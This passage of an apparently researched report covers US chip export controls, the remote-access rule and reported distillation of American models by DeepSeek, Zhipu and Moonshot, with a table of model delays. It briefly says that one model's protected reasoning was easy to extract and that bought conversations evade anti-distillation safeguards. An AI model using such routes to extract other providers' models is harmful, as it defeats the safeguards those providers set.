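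Zhipu had less choice than DeepSeek about using Chinese chips. BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025, and by November 2026 it had partly switched on a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. DeepSeek faced many more public accusations but was not listed, and it apparently started V4 on Nvidia chips. Two companies are too few to prove much, but the comparison suggests that losing lawful access to US chips pushes a developer towards Chinese ones more than bad publicity does.

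Beijing responded to the remote-access rule the day after BIS released it. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of American law to other countries' trade. The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal business between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also called for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

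Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the warning came days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. The condition attached to the warning gave both leaders room to settle the matter. The ministry was plainly reacting to the export control, since it did not address the evidence about DeepSeek's chips that DePue had published five days earlier.

### The delays reported in November 2026

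By late November, Chinese developers were "suddenly confronting a dire future", according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. The American government had just restricted chip rentals, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distill. However, the most specific reports were about Zhipu and Moonshot rather than DeepSeek.

| Developer | What had already happened | What sources expected |
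|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No delayed model reported | Its lag behind the best American models could grow from 3 to 6 months to 9 months without distillation |
| Zhipu | Missed its November target for GLM-5.5 | Release in the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Safeguards slowed its work; it cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell capacity in Indonesia | A year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it lost all overseas computing |

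The figures for Zhipu and Moonshot's release schedule come from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had designed GLM-5.5 with about three trillion parameters. One source said the delay so far was partly due to safeguards against distillation. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain most of a missed November target, but the source thought it could delay the release further.

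Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week and said a new design let the model's 750 billion parameters perform like two or three trillion. If that is right, missing the date for GLM-5.5 set the company back less than the postponed model's size suggests.

Moonshot was more exposed to the rule because it trained its models on computing power rented abroad. It was looking for capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chip makers, according to Constantin's summary of a Reuters report. Losing all overseas access could delay its next major model, Kimi K4, until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot had also begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, apparently because OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs harder to copy.

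The claim about DeepSeek appears in The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers reportedly made the estimate internally in October, before BIS released its rule, so it covers the loss of distillation but not of rented chips. The article gives no source for the estimate. Its subheading refers to stalled flagship models at both Zhipu and DeepSeek, but the text beneath describes none at DeepSeek. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) applies a figure of up to nine months to Chinese models generally.

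If the estimate is genuine, it is more damaging than anything DeepSeek has said in public, because it would mean that its own researchers assumed the company benefited from distilling American models. It would also mean that the benefit is limited, since losing access would delay DeepSeek by three to six months. That is substantial in AI but hard to reconcile with the claim by the NSA, CISA and FBI that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese developers' strategy. However, the gap could keep growing after the first nine months, so the estimate doesn't establish how much DeepSeek depends on American models.

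All these sources may have had reasons to emphasize American pressure. A developer that has missed a deadline would rather blame Washington than its own engineers, and people who want looser chip rules can use the delays to show how much the current rules hurt. The missed release date is the best-supported claim, because anyone can see that GLM-5.5 has not been released.

### Whether DeepSeek stopped anything

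In South Korea, DeepSeek stopped transferring users' prompts to Beijing before downloads of its app resumed. This is the clearest case of the company ending a disputed practice, and no American accusation about chips or distillation led to a comparable change.

DeepSeek was reportedly still distilling in the autumn of 2026. In late October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the report to sources with direct knowledge of the matter, who said that the DeepSeek model that benefited was V4.1-Flash 1017. That model came out about six weeks after Astra, which was long enough to collect Astra's answers and use them in post-training.

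The report relies on unnamed people, and neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI has confirmed it. If the report is right, DeepSeek used the new model almost as soon as it could, even though Anthropic had named the company in February and American diplomats had raised its conduct with governments around the world in April. DeepSeek also had an opportunity, because Astra's protected reasoning was much easier to extract than its November successor's.

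Good evidence that DeepSeek had stopped distilling American models would have to include figures from several providers, counted the same way over many months, or an outside audit of DeepSeek's training data. Lower traffic from DeepSeek to Claude or ChatGPT would not be enough, because the company could switch to Google's or Meta's models, as Moonshot reportedly did, or buy conversations that other customers had with American models. Martindale describes buying conversations as much harder to block than direct extraction.

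Better evidence about rented chips may come soon. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the November rule's limit need a licence by 17 February 2027. If DeepSeek is among their customers, a licence application could reveal this to BIS, though the public might never see it. Smuggling is harder to check, because a company could stop buying chips and keep training for years on those it already had. A Huawei-trained successor to V4 wouldn't show whether DeepSeek had used smuggled chips either, since it could keep its Nvidia chips for research or for serving customers.

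Anthropic and OpenAI could already publish how many new accounts they trace to DeepSeek each month, including those they close before any data gets out. That number should fall if DeepSeek has given up distilling. If safeguards have only blocked it, the company would probably keep opening accounts but get less from each one.
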